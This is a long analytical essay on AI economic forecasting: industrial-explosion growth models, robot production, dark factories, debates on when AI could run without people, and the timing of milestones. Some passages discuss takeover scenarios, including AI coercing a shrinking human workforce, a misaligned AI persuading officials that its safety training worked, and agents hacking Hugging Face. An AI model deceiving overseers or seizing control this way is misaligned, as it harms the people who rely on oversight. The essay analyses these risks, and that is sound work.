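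If every plant ran around the clock, the fourth row would rise to 0.95, a doubling time of nine months. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour.

The cost of robots has little effect on these figures because robots would pay for themselves so quickly. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and works around the clock, all year, at $30 an hour. It would do about $260,000 of work a year and earn back its price in six weeks. If robots and the computers that control them cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a little over two years at present operating hours.

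#### Getting there from today's economy

The United States couldn't start growing this fast as soon as AI became capable enough, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this transition industry by industry, without letting people's consumption fall. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry uses energy. In the model, if half of output goes to investment and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

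In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into a self-reproducing robot sector each year, and in about 12 years if they put in 0.1%. Investing 130 times less makes the doubling take less than three times as long, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own production rather than from outside investment.

Production methods would also change once labour became cheap. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. The older mill uses less capital per tonne of steel, so it might be the better choice in an economy with abundant robot labour. Using more labour-intensive methods, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

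At that speed, construction delays matter much more. If capital produces *a* times its value each year and takes τ years to install, the growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *a* × e^(−*g*τ), ignoring wear. With a six-month delay, raising *a* tenfold from 0.8 to 8 raises the growth rate only fourfold, from about 0.6 to 2.4 per year.

### Materials, demand and permission

Shortages of raw materials seem the most natural objection. Copper may be the clearest case. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would require mining about as much again, from poorer ore. But mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so Binder finds that even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring. Oil is more of a problem, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. An economy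 that switched to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years to double.

Demand might run short instead. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* wondered who would buy a car every other day. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That leaves plenty of room for growth at first, but a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. Beyond that, his argument relies more on people wanting new kinds of goods and on competition between companies and countries. Armies, for instance, may want more weapons as long as their rivals are getting more.

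Governments could also ban or heavily restrict the robots. Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that regulation could stop it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would soon be much richer. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival. This argument is good for factories in general but weaker for advanced chips, because so few companies can make them that a handful of governments might be able to delay everyone.

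Some tasks may resist automation for a long time. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. This works if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but most of the freed workers wouldn't know how to repair chip-making equipment. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that such "weak links" would restrain a growth explosion.

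Chips may be the most important bottleneck. One reader of Binder's series thought they could easily become the main limit on growth, since chip-making is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that investors could make up for long delays by starting more plants. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and he acknowledged that one of the larger industries in his tables could contain a hidden bottleneck.

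Binder's calculation makes a convincing case that if machines could do every job in production, neither materials nor capital would hold growth to a few per cent a year. It does not show when machines will be able to do every job, or whether people will let them. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview with Binder in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood".

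### How many robots the world makes now

Epoch AI's researchers Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output for five kinds of robot:

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
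| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but it is not very informative. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Production of robotic arms, which already do a great deal of factory work, is growing the most slowly. Production of humanoids is growing the fastest, but from a tiny base, and Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably anomalous because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

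They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. In comparable cases, such as wartime weapons production, a surge in demand multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. A similar shock could cut the doubling time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to 10 to 16 months.

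Building new factories would delay the response. A Chinese company in a great hurry could build a factory in six to nine months, while most Western companies would need at least two years, or six to ten months if they converted an existing car plant. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and up to 120,000 to run them.

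The supply of parts is a tighter limit. A motor spins quickly but weakly, so a robot's joints need reducers, precise gears that trade speed for force. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Even if each robot did the work of four people, as Binder assumes, those 500,000 would replace only 2 million workers.

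Suppliers can expand, since reducers are much easier to make than chips. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They mostly leave out robots that help make robots, and assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion, so their figures describe the years before an industrial explosion.

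### What humanoids and dark factories do in late 2026

Humanoid robot output has kept rising since that study. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The counts are rough. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100, another from Counterpoint of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

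Few of these robots work in manufacturing. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year. Guiding visitors and shoppers accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. By Counterpoint's count, factories therefore received fewer than 3,000 humanoids in those six months. Agibot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and Galbot's robots passed an acceptance test on a line at the battery maker CATL in March. But public-facing services accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

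Western companies are at an earlier stage. Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid in California in October and might deliver some to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*).

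Factories without workers on the floor already exist, and they mostly use specialised machines. They are called "dark factories" because they can run with the lights off. *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践* (Zou, 2026) describes a visit to one at Shenyang Machine Tool in north-east China. The example matters here because machine tools make the parts of other machines. Carts on rails carry parts to more than ten large machining centres, then to cleaning and inspection. Previously, each worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. The company has converted three workshops, and a manager says automation made production 50% more efficient.

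Even so, an inspector spends the night in a control room watching the machines' temperatures and positions on a screen. Similarly, at an ore-processing plant described by Wu and Hong (2026) in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, robots patrol and clean while staff control the process from two kilometres away. These factories have moved people away from the machines but have not shown that they could run without people. By Cotra's removal test, a factory that can run alone for a night has not reached adequacy if it would stop for good at the first serious breakdown. It also depends on people outside it for its metal, electricity and spare parts.

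### Could AI keep itself going?

Self-sufficient AIs, in Cotra's sense, would have to repair the power stations and data centres that keep them running, with no people to help. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings to hold them. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that over longer periods they would have to find new materials when old sources ran out and protect themselves from dangers such as solar storms.

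Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree widely in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about when this could happen. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

#### Hands, brains and repairs

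Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because their control systems are poor. Lee attributes more of the problem to their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing.

Human operators provide some evidence for Cotra's view. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks, which suggests that a good enough controller can do a lot with a crude hand. The robot maker Figure reports that its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household jobs, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% when it left its data on human behaviour out of their training (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory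 pilots and home trials*). The remaining failures could come from the hands, the software or both.

Better hands may also make robots harder to produce. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other manufacturers did the same, each humanoid might need at least three times as many reducers.

Lee's other objection is that robots break. A person can work for decades and heals after a cut, while a robot might have to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out. He became cautious because of Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of repairs and thin profits.

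In the growth formula, frequent breakdowns raise δ, the rate at which capital wears out. They would slow an industrial explosion only modestly if robots remained a small part of all capital, as they are in Binder's model. But self-sufficiency also requires the AIs to make every repair themselves. If one common fault needed a human mechanic, then however cheap robots were to build, they would gradually stop working once the mechanics were gone.

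#### Who knows how to run a chip plant

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because replacing the specialists would be profitable, and that future AI may learn so efficiently that it could start from the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Her first reply is a fair answer to the thought experiment, in which the knowledge vanishes overnight, because in her forecast AI works alongside the specialists for years before it has to work without them.

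That reply depends on how much chip makers would gain from automation. Lee doubts that a plant would run much faster without people, and if it didn't, the owner would save only their wages. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, think the larger gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and American plants struggle to find people with the right training. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but if the shortage is of specialist expertise, he is not sure automation would solve it.

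The incentive to train specialised AI is weaker further up the supply chain. A chip plant depends on thousands of products, and few companies would pay to train AI for each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, much as general language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together after decades of specialised programs. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots being able to do tasks they weren't trained for.

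#### Routes without humanoids

AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find some way to do without people, but he thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere near building one that is as energy-efficient and can also land on a branch.

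Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than one that walks. Production would become much more efficient, but it would not be self-sufficient, because people would still bring the machines parts and fix them.

### What would count as evidence

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch over the next few years, but they would interpret some of it differently:

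| Observation | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids become numerous, cheap and reliable | Supports her forecast | Suggests that self-sufficiency could come much sooner than he expected |
| Specialised machines spread through chip plants and power stations, but few humanoids appear | Supports her forecast | Suggests that people will keep an essential role |
| General-purpose robot control stops improving | Would make her expect the robot route to take longer | Fits his forecast |

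Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. The number has risen rapidly in 2026, but he was thinking of robots that replace workers, and most of those shipped this year entertain people, guide shoppers or take part in research. A rise in factory orders, with figures on how often the robots need repair, would be stronger evidence against his view.

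The dark factory in Shenyang doesn't clearly support either Cotra's forecast or Lee's. It is the kind of automation Cotra hopes to see more of, but it still has a person in the control room, as Lee would predict. A better test of their forecasts would be whether the last few jobs disappear over the next several years or remain while production expands.

### When a few people would be enough

AI could become much less dependent on people long before it became self-sufficient. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone in which a small group of unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions from AI. This is close to the first stage of the industrial explosion, except that the workers fill the gaps left by robots instead of doing most of the physical work. Lee thinks a milestone like Cotra's could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency.

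Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would be needed to keep AI running. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she can imagine that number falling to thousands. Lee thinks tens of millions might still be necessary even if AI directed them, because the remaining tasks, such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing a pole to fix a broken cable, have to be done on site around the world.

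The last few per cent of automation greatly affect how many people are needed to keep AI running. Suppose the work takes 30 million people. Automating 99% of it would leave 300,000, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. A factory owner might hardly notice the difference, since the first 99% would already have saved nearly all the wages.

Reducing the number of human workers AI needs from millions to a few thousand could affect the risk of an AI takeover more than the final reduction to zero. Millions of workers in many countries could refuse to cooperate, and AI that depended on them would have a strong reason to keep them alive. A few thousand would be far easier to coerce, or to recruit from people who wanted to help. Cotra thinks AI might take control while it still needed people for important physical tasks, so she warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to put safeguards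 in place.

Nobody knows with any confidence how many people AI could lose today without running into trouble. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI, record which tasks people and machines do at each step, and track that number. Without such a map, she expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the remaining people are still essential.

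## Is automating research more important than automating ordinary work?

Few people are researchers, so AI that could staff every laboratory in the world would still leave most paid work to people. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think forecasters focus too much on research for roughly this reason. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, even after it can do research too.

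Their case rests on four claims:

- **Past growth:** formal research explains only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988.
- **Incentives:** a company keeps only a small part of the benefit of its research, so it has more reason to use AI for other work.
- **Compute:** automating AI research alone probably wouldn't cause a lasting acceleration, because more researchers would need more computing power for experiments.
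- **Abilities:** AI that could do the whole of a researcher's job could do most other jobs as well.

Some people expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs, over several years or even decades, before it transforms science. They call this a "general automation explosion".

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI that did all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) reports that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, so an increase of that size would at least double growth.

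The claim about compute depends on how well AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, which can't be determined from existing data. The other three claims are easier to examine.

### Where the one-fifth comes from

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when workers get more equipment or skills, and when the same workers and equipment produce more, which economists call growth in total factor productivity. Erdil and Barnett use official figures for 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Total factor productivity contributed 0.8 percentage points of that growth, including 0.2 points from research funded by private firms. They attribute another 0.2 points, a quarter of the total factor productivity contribution, to government research. Together, private and government research account for 0.4 points, or 21% of labour productivity growth.

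The figure for private research counts only spillovers, the benefits to firms other than the one that paid for the research, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The total effect also includes what the paying firm gains. FRED's index of that direct contribution, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, rose by about 0.12% a year over the same period.

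The figure for government research is a little too high. Erdil and Barnett took it from the original version of *The Returns to Government R&D* by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), who have since lowered their estimate from a quarter of total factor productivity growth to a fifth.

| Contribution to annual productivity growth | Erdil and Barnett | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from private research | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
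| Government research | 0.20 points | 0.16 points |
| Direct returns to private research | not counted | 0.12 points |
| Total | 0.40 points | 0.48 points |
| Share of labour productivity growth | 21% | 25% |

How we count equipment matters more than either correction. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of productivity growth to workers having more capital. But firms buy more machines partly because research has made them worth buying. When Jones includes the investment that total factor productivity growth causes as part of its contribution, that contribution accounts for 80% of the growth in output per hour between 1948 and 2013.

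The same adjustment applies to research. Erdil and Barnett assume that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%. In a standard growth model with that value, each percentage point of growth from better technology eventually adds 1/0.6, or about 1.7, points to growth in output per hour. The adjustment raises the 0.48 points to 0.8, or 42% of the total.

Some economists would put research's share higher still. Jones (2002) attributes 80% of recent US growth to rising research intensity and education together. Erdil and Barnett reasonably object to models that assume all productivity growth comes from research, since firms also improve through better management, practice and copying each other. Research probably accounts for a quarter to two-fifths of past growth, which is up to twice Erdil and Barnett's estimate but still less than half of the total.

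### A slow-growing input

An input can contribute little to growth because it isn't very productive or because its supply has grown slowly, as the supply of researchers has. One reader made this point in the comments on *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Scientists take decades to raise and educate, can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. AI would remove all of these limits together, so we can infer little from past growth about what would follow.

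Barnett replied that the comparison should be between scaling up research and scaling up labour in general. Economists measure the effect of scaling up an input with the elasticity of output, the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1%. Erdil and Barnett put it at about 0.6 for labour and suggest it is about a fifth of that, or 0.12, for research. By these estimates, if AI doubled both, the extra labour would raise output much more than the extra research would.

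But doubling the research workforce takes far fewer AIs. By their figures, the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Suppose each AI is as productive as the people it joins, and everything else stays the same. The gain in output is then:

gain = (1 + AIs added / people already there)^elasticity − 1

| Number of AIs, compared with the whole workforce | Gain if all do research | Gain if all do ordinary work |
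|---|---|---|
| 5% as many | 9% | 3% |
| Equally many | 44% | 52% |
| Ten times as many | 89% | 320% |

While AIs are scarce, they raise output more by doing research than by doing ordinary work. Ordinary work becomes the more productive use of them a little before there are as many AIs as human workers. Erdil and Barnett's own numbers therefore support using AI for research first and for everything else later.

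This calculation overstates the benefit of automating research in two ways. The elasticity of 0.12 reflects laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so adding researchers alone would achieve less. Research also takes longer to have an effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that extra government spending on civilian research clearly raises productivity only after 8 to 15 years. Automating ordinary work raises output at once, and the machines' owners can reinvest the proceeds in more machines.

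Growth theory gives Erdil and Barnett some support. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes a 2017 model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which the sectors hardest to improve would limit growth even if AI produced all new ideas. A newer model allows explosive growth despite such bottlenecks, but only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In both models, automating ordinary work matters because it removes bottlenecks that would otherwise limit the growth from new ideas.

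Erdil and Barnett's claim about incentives is weaker. An AI company that finds a better training method can use it in its own next model and keep it secret for a while, whereas a drug company may see rivals build on its discoveries. Erdil and Barnett also note that US spending on capital is about five times private spending on research, which roughly matches what each contributes to growth. This would be good evidence if firms spent in proportion to the benefit to society. But Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140% to 210% on civilian government research, which suggests that society badly underfunds at least some research.

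### Does doing research require being able to do everything?

Erdil and Barnett's most important claim for forecasting is that AI research requires nearly all human mental abilities. If they are right, AI will become able to automate AI research at about the same time as it reaches general superiority, and there is little reason to forecast the two separately.

Their main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 tasks from the O\*NET database of occupations and judged whether AI could do each by abstract reasoning alone, which for them includes writing, coding and mathematics. They thought AI could do six, but only one of the five most important. The rest required work such as handling tissue samples, using laboratory equipment and directing long studies. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it too classified much of the work as needing physical presence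 or complex use of computers.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to automate medicine before office work, but it applies much less well to AI research. The most important task on the medical scientist's list is following safety procedures with toxic materials, and AI researchers do almost no work of that kind.

An AI that could run a research project for months would have to use unfamiliar software, notice when a result looked wrong, and work with other people. It could therefore probably learn the mental side of other jobs, such as accounting or law. But it might not be able to do those jobs right away, just as a brilliant physicist could presumably learn tax law but wouldn't be ready to file someone's tax return tomorrow. Erdil and Barnett's claim is convincing if it means that an AI that can do research could learn most other office jobs, but doubtful if it means that the AI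 could already do them.

#### What the laboratories train for

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka argues that every serious AI competitor is trying to automate AI research and has little reason to automate anything else yet, except to earn or raise money. He expects fairly steady progress on research tasks because companies put so much effort into them. He predicts that publicly available models will do much worse at unrelated work than they could with suitable training for a year or two, before catching up quickly.

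Automation would then seem more sudden to a novelist or teacher than to a researcher. Erdil and Barnett predict nearly the opposite, with ordinary jobs automated gradually and research fully automated late.

AI can speed up research without doing the whole job, and Paleka thinks companies are probably training it for time-consuming tasks such as fixing failed experiments and spotting oddities in data. Companies can often check the results automatically, or record their own staff doing the work and train AI to imitate them. Unreliable help also does less harm in research than in many other jobs, such as surgery, because a bad idea wastes some computing time but doesn't put a patient's life at risk.

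Events in 2026 fit Paleka's order better. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. The two results are not strictly comparable, because ordinary firms may be slow to adopt tools that already work. Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up, which favours Erdil and Barnett's view. AI companies also still need their researchers, so AI might take over many ordinary jobs before it does all of AI research.

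#### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues show how AI research could accelerate while other work does not. Their model separates a narrow ability, improving algorithms, from a broad ability, doing economically useful work. Whether the feedback loop in AI research accelerates depends only on the narrow ability. Better algorithms also improve the broad ability, but a lack of data on ordinary jobs could make each algorithmic improvement help less than the last.

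They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could solve old problems in mathematics while progress in less well-defined work stayed slow. But the gap might close abruptly if an AI built to do well on benchmarks discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would make other jobs much easier for AI to learn.

Current systems have uneven abilities. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Yet it put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%. This suggests that much of AI research depends on more than this kind of coding ability.

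80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it by having AI run simulated vending machines and a real café. Because of this gap, an automated coder could arrive long before AI that can do most office jobs. But choosing a research direction is messy too, so AI that can do all of AI research might arrive only shortly before AI that can do those jobs.

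### What "more important" means

Erdil and Barnett's conclusion about economic value is mostly right. Once AIs are plentiful and can do most jobs, they will probably produce more value by doing those jobs than by doing research. Revenue from ordinary work also helps pay for the chips that AI research needs. Their argument does not show that ordinary work will be automated first, or that economic value is the right measure of importance.

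Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which rival powers keep their best AI research secret. Each power might gain dangerous new abilities while the world economy grew at its usual rate, because nobody was selling the technology.

Military research can have large strategic effects without having large economic ones. Fieldhouse and Mertens find little evidence that extra spending on defence research raises productivity within 15 years, perhaps because so much of that research is secret. Their estimates for defence are imprecise. Someone who judged research only by its effect on growth might overlook the strategic importance of the research behind nuclear weapons.

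Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the strategic view furthest. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he argues that automating AI research alone would be enough to cause a huge acceleration, because companies could soon run as many as 100 million automated researchers. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he expects superintelligence to become the "most important national defense project" of the United States.

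The ranking of the thresholds changes with the kind of importance. The table gives rough judgements of the direct effects in the first few years after AI crosses each one:

| What AI automates | Economic output | Military and political power | Notice that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Fourth: the industry employs few people | First: one company or state could gain a lead in many abilities at once | Least: it can happen inside a company |
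| Science in general | Third: trials and construction delay many benefits | Third: it could produce new weapons, but someone has to build them | Some: scientists publish, except in secret programmes |
| Factories that build machines | Second: growth is fast but starts from a small base | Second: they could produce weapons in huge numbers | A lot: robots, mines and power stations are hard to hide |
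| Ordinary work | First: it covers most of what people earn | Fourth: wealth turns into power slowly | Most: people notice when they lose their jobs |

The first column would look very different if it included the later effects of automating AI research. If automating AI research brought forward the automation of everything else by ten years, its value would include ten years of extra output. Erdil and Barnett would reply that compute, not research, will determine how fast automation proceeds, so this part of the disagreement depends on their claim about compute.

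The order in the second column depends on how long a conflict lasts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress accelerated, small differences in companies' technical skills could lead to large differences in their power. Such a lead would matter most if its owner could use it quickly, for example to disable a rival's computers. In a conflict lasting many years, a country whose factories doubled their output every year could overtake one with only cleverer software.

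The third column matters because people can only respond to what they see. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion well before AI transforms the economy, which would give voters time to demand new rules. If Paleka is right, governments may instead spend a year or two seeing AI that seems mediocre at most jobs while the companies' research accelerates, so job losses would alert them late.

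### Abilities that could be decisive before research

Some other ability might prove decisive before AI automates either research or ordinary work. Kokotajlo suggests that the skills needed to win a political or military struggle may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy. A misaligned AI might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would already believe, rather than defeat a government. He also worries that persuasion tools used by people could damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer deal with the risks of AI.

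Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is about destruction rather than control. As Paleka summarises it, a catastrophe follows if a technology such as engineered pandemics becomes widely available, no defence exists, and some people want to use it. AI could help meet the first condition without being able to improve itself or do a person's job. Kokotajlo adds that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, but none can accelerate world economic growth.

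Hacking is the strongest candidate for a capability that arrived before fully automated AI research. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. No company had fully automated AI research by then. But breaking into a company's computers falls far short of taking lasting control of anything. The victims can repair their systems, defenders can use AI too, and the attacking AI still depends on people to run its data centres.

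Kokotajlo presents his scenarios as possibilities without estimating how likely each one is, and his argument relies on how many there are. If there were five independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance of coming before faster growth, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 23%. But most of the routes require AI to be unusually good at strategy while people fail to notice, so they are probably not independent, and the true figure could be lower.

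Automated research could also produce several of these abilities quickly. In a scenario Kokotajlo calls a "sonic boom", research tools improve so fast that by the time one generation of technology has raised economic growth, later generations already exist, and at least one is dangerous enough to put the outcome beyond human control.

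## How the choice of threshold changes timelines and takeoff forecasts

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was early 2030 for AI research parity and mid-2032 for AI production parity. She also gave dates for four other milestones, so "Cotra's timeline" could refer to any of six dates.

### One forecaster, several dates

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she thought AI research adequacy was very close. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expected AI production to pass through the same three levels later, at a pace that depended mainly on how quickly companies could install AI in enough places and build enough robots.

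Ryan Greenblatt compared his forecasts with hers in a post for Redwood Research. His median for AI research parity was early 2031, about a year after hers. His median for the physical milestone was late 2034, more than two years after hers, but his version was harder to reach because it also covered everything needed to win a war.

Greenblatt also estimated the chance of reaching each milestone by particular dates. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of his post, lists these figures:

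| Milestone | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 11% | 27% | 39% |
| AI research parity | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| Parity in AI production and war | 3% | 9% | 17% |

So the same person, with the same view of AI progress, gave probabilities from 17% to 39% for the end of 2028, depending on the threshold. The automated coder is more likely than research parity at every date, presumably because it only has to replace a company's programmers, while parity also requires replacing the people who decide what to try. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026). He concluded that everything was in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. He was less sure that models would become creative enough to replace researchers as a source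 of new ideas, and thought this depended on scaling trends continuing.

Greenblatt warned that his numbers were unstable. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he first placed himself between Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, then examined his figures more closely and found he was near Lifland. He made these forecasts months before METR found that Anthropic had sped up more than he expected.

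### The gap between two medians

Greenblatt's median dates for AI research parity and top-expert-dominating AI are about three and a half years apart. But his median estimate of the time between them, if parity comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. Both figures can be right, because subtracting one median date from the other doesn't necessarily give the median time between the two milestones.

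The median dates for two milestones can be much further apart than the time it will probably take to get from one to the other. Suppose the first milestone has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the second then takes one or ten more years with the same odds, however long the first took. The median for each step is one year, but both steps are quick only 36% of the time, so the second milestone will probably not have arrived by year two. The next date it can arrive is year 11, after one quick step and one slow one. The chance that it has arrived by then is 84%, so its median date is year 11, ten years after the first milestone's.

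Averages do not have this problem. The first milestone is reached after 4.6 years on average and the second after 9.2, so the second step takes 4.6 years on average. However, a small chance of a very long delay can pull an average far above the typical case.

The typical gap between parity and later milestones shrinks further because early parity is correlated with faster progress afterwards. If AI research turns out to be easier to automate than people thought, parity will come early and later milestones will probably follow quickly. Greenblatt would expect a shorter gap if parity came in mid-2028 than if it came at his median date.

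Cotra's median dates for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart. The typical gap between the two milestones could be considerably shorter, so a list of median dates tends to exaggerate how much time a government would have to react.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its model to forecast the whole sequence. The model has 33 parameters, and the forecasters run it many times with different values. They use the same equations throughout but divide the results into three stages.

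The first stage ends with an automated coder. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute building one would take and when the leading company will have that much. Growth in effective compute could slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment or hiring, or speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste must match the best person's. Its length depends on how much the faster coding helps when experiment compute is scarce, how good AI's taste is when the coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. If taste is only a little behind coding, the stage could be short. By August 2026 the forecasters had seen early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers.

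The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, and progress may speed up or fade along the way.

This model's date for superintelligence is therefore more uncertain than its date for the automated coder, because it depends on all three stages rather than only the first. Any error in the first stage also affects the later ones, so the project has spent much of its effort on forecasting when the automated coder will arrive.

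### Three ways to date the automated coder

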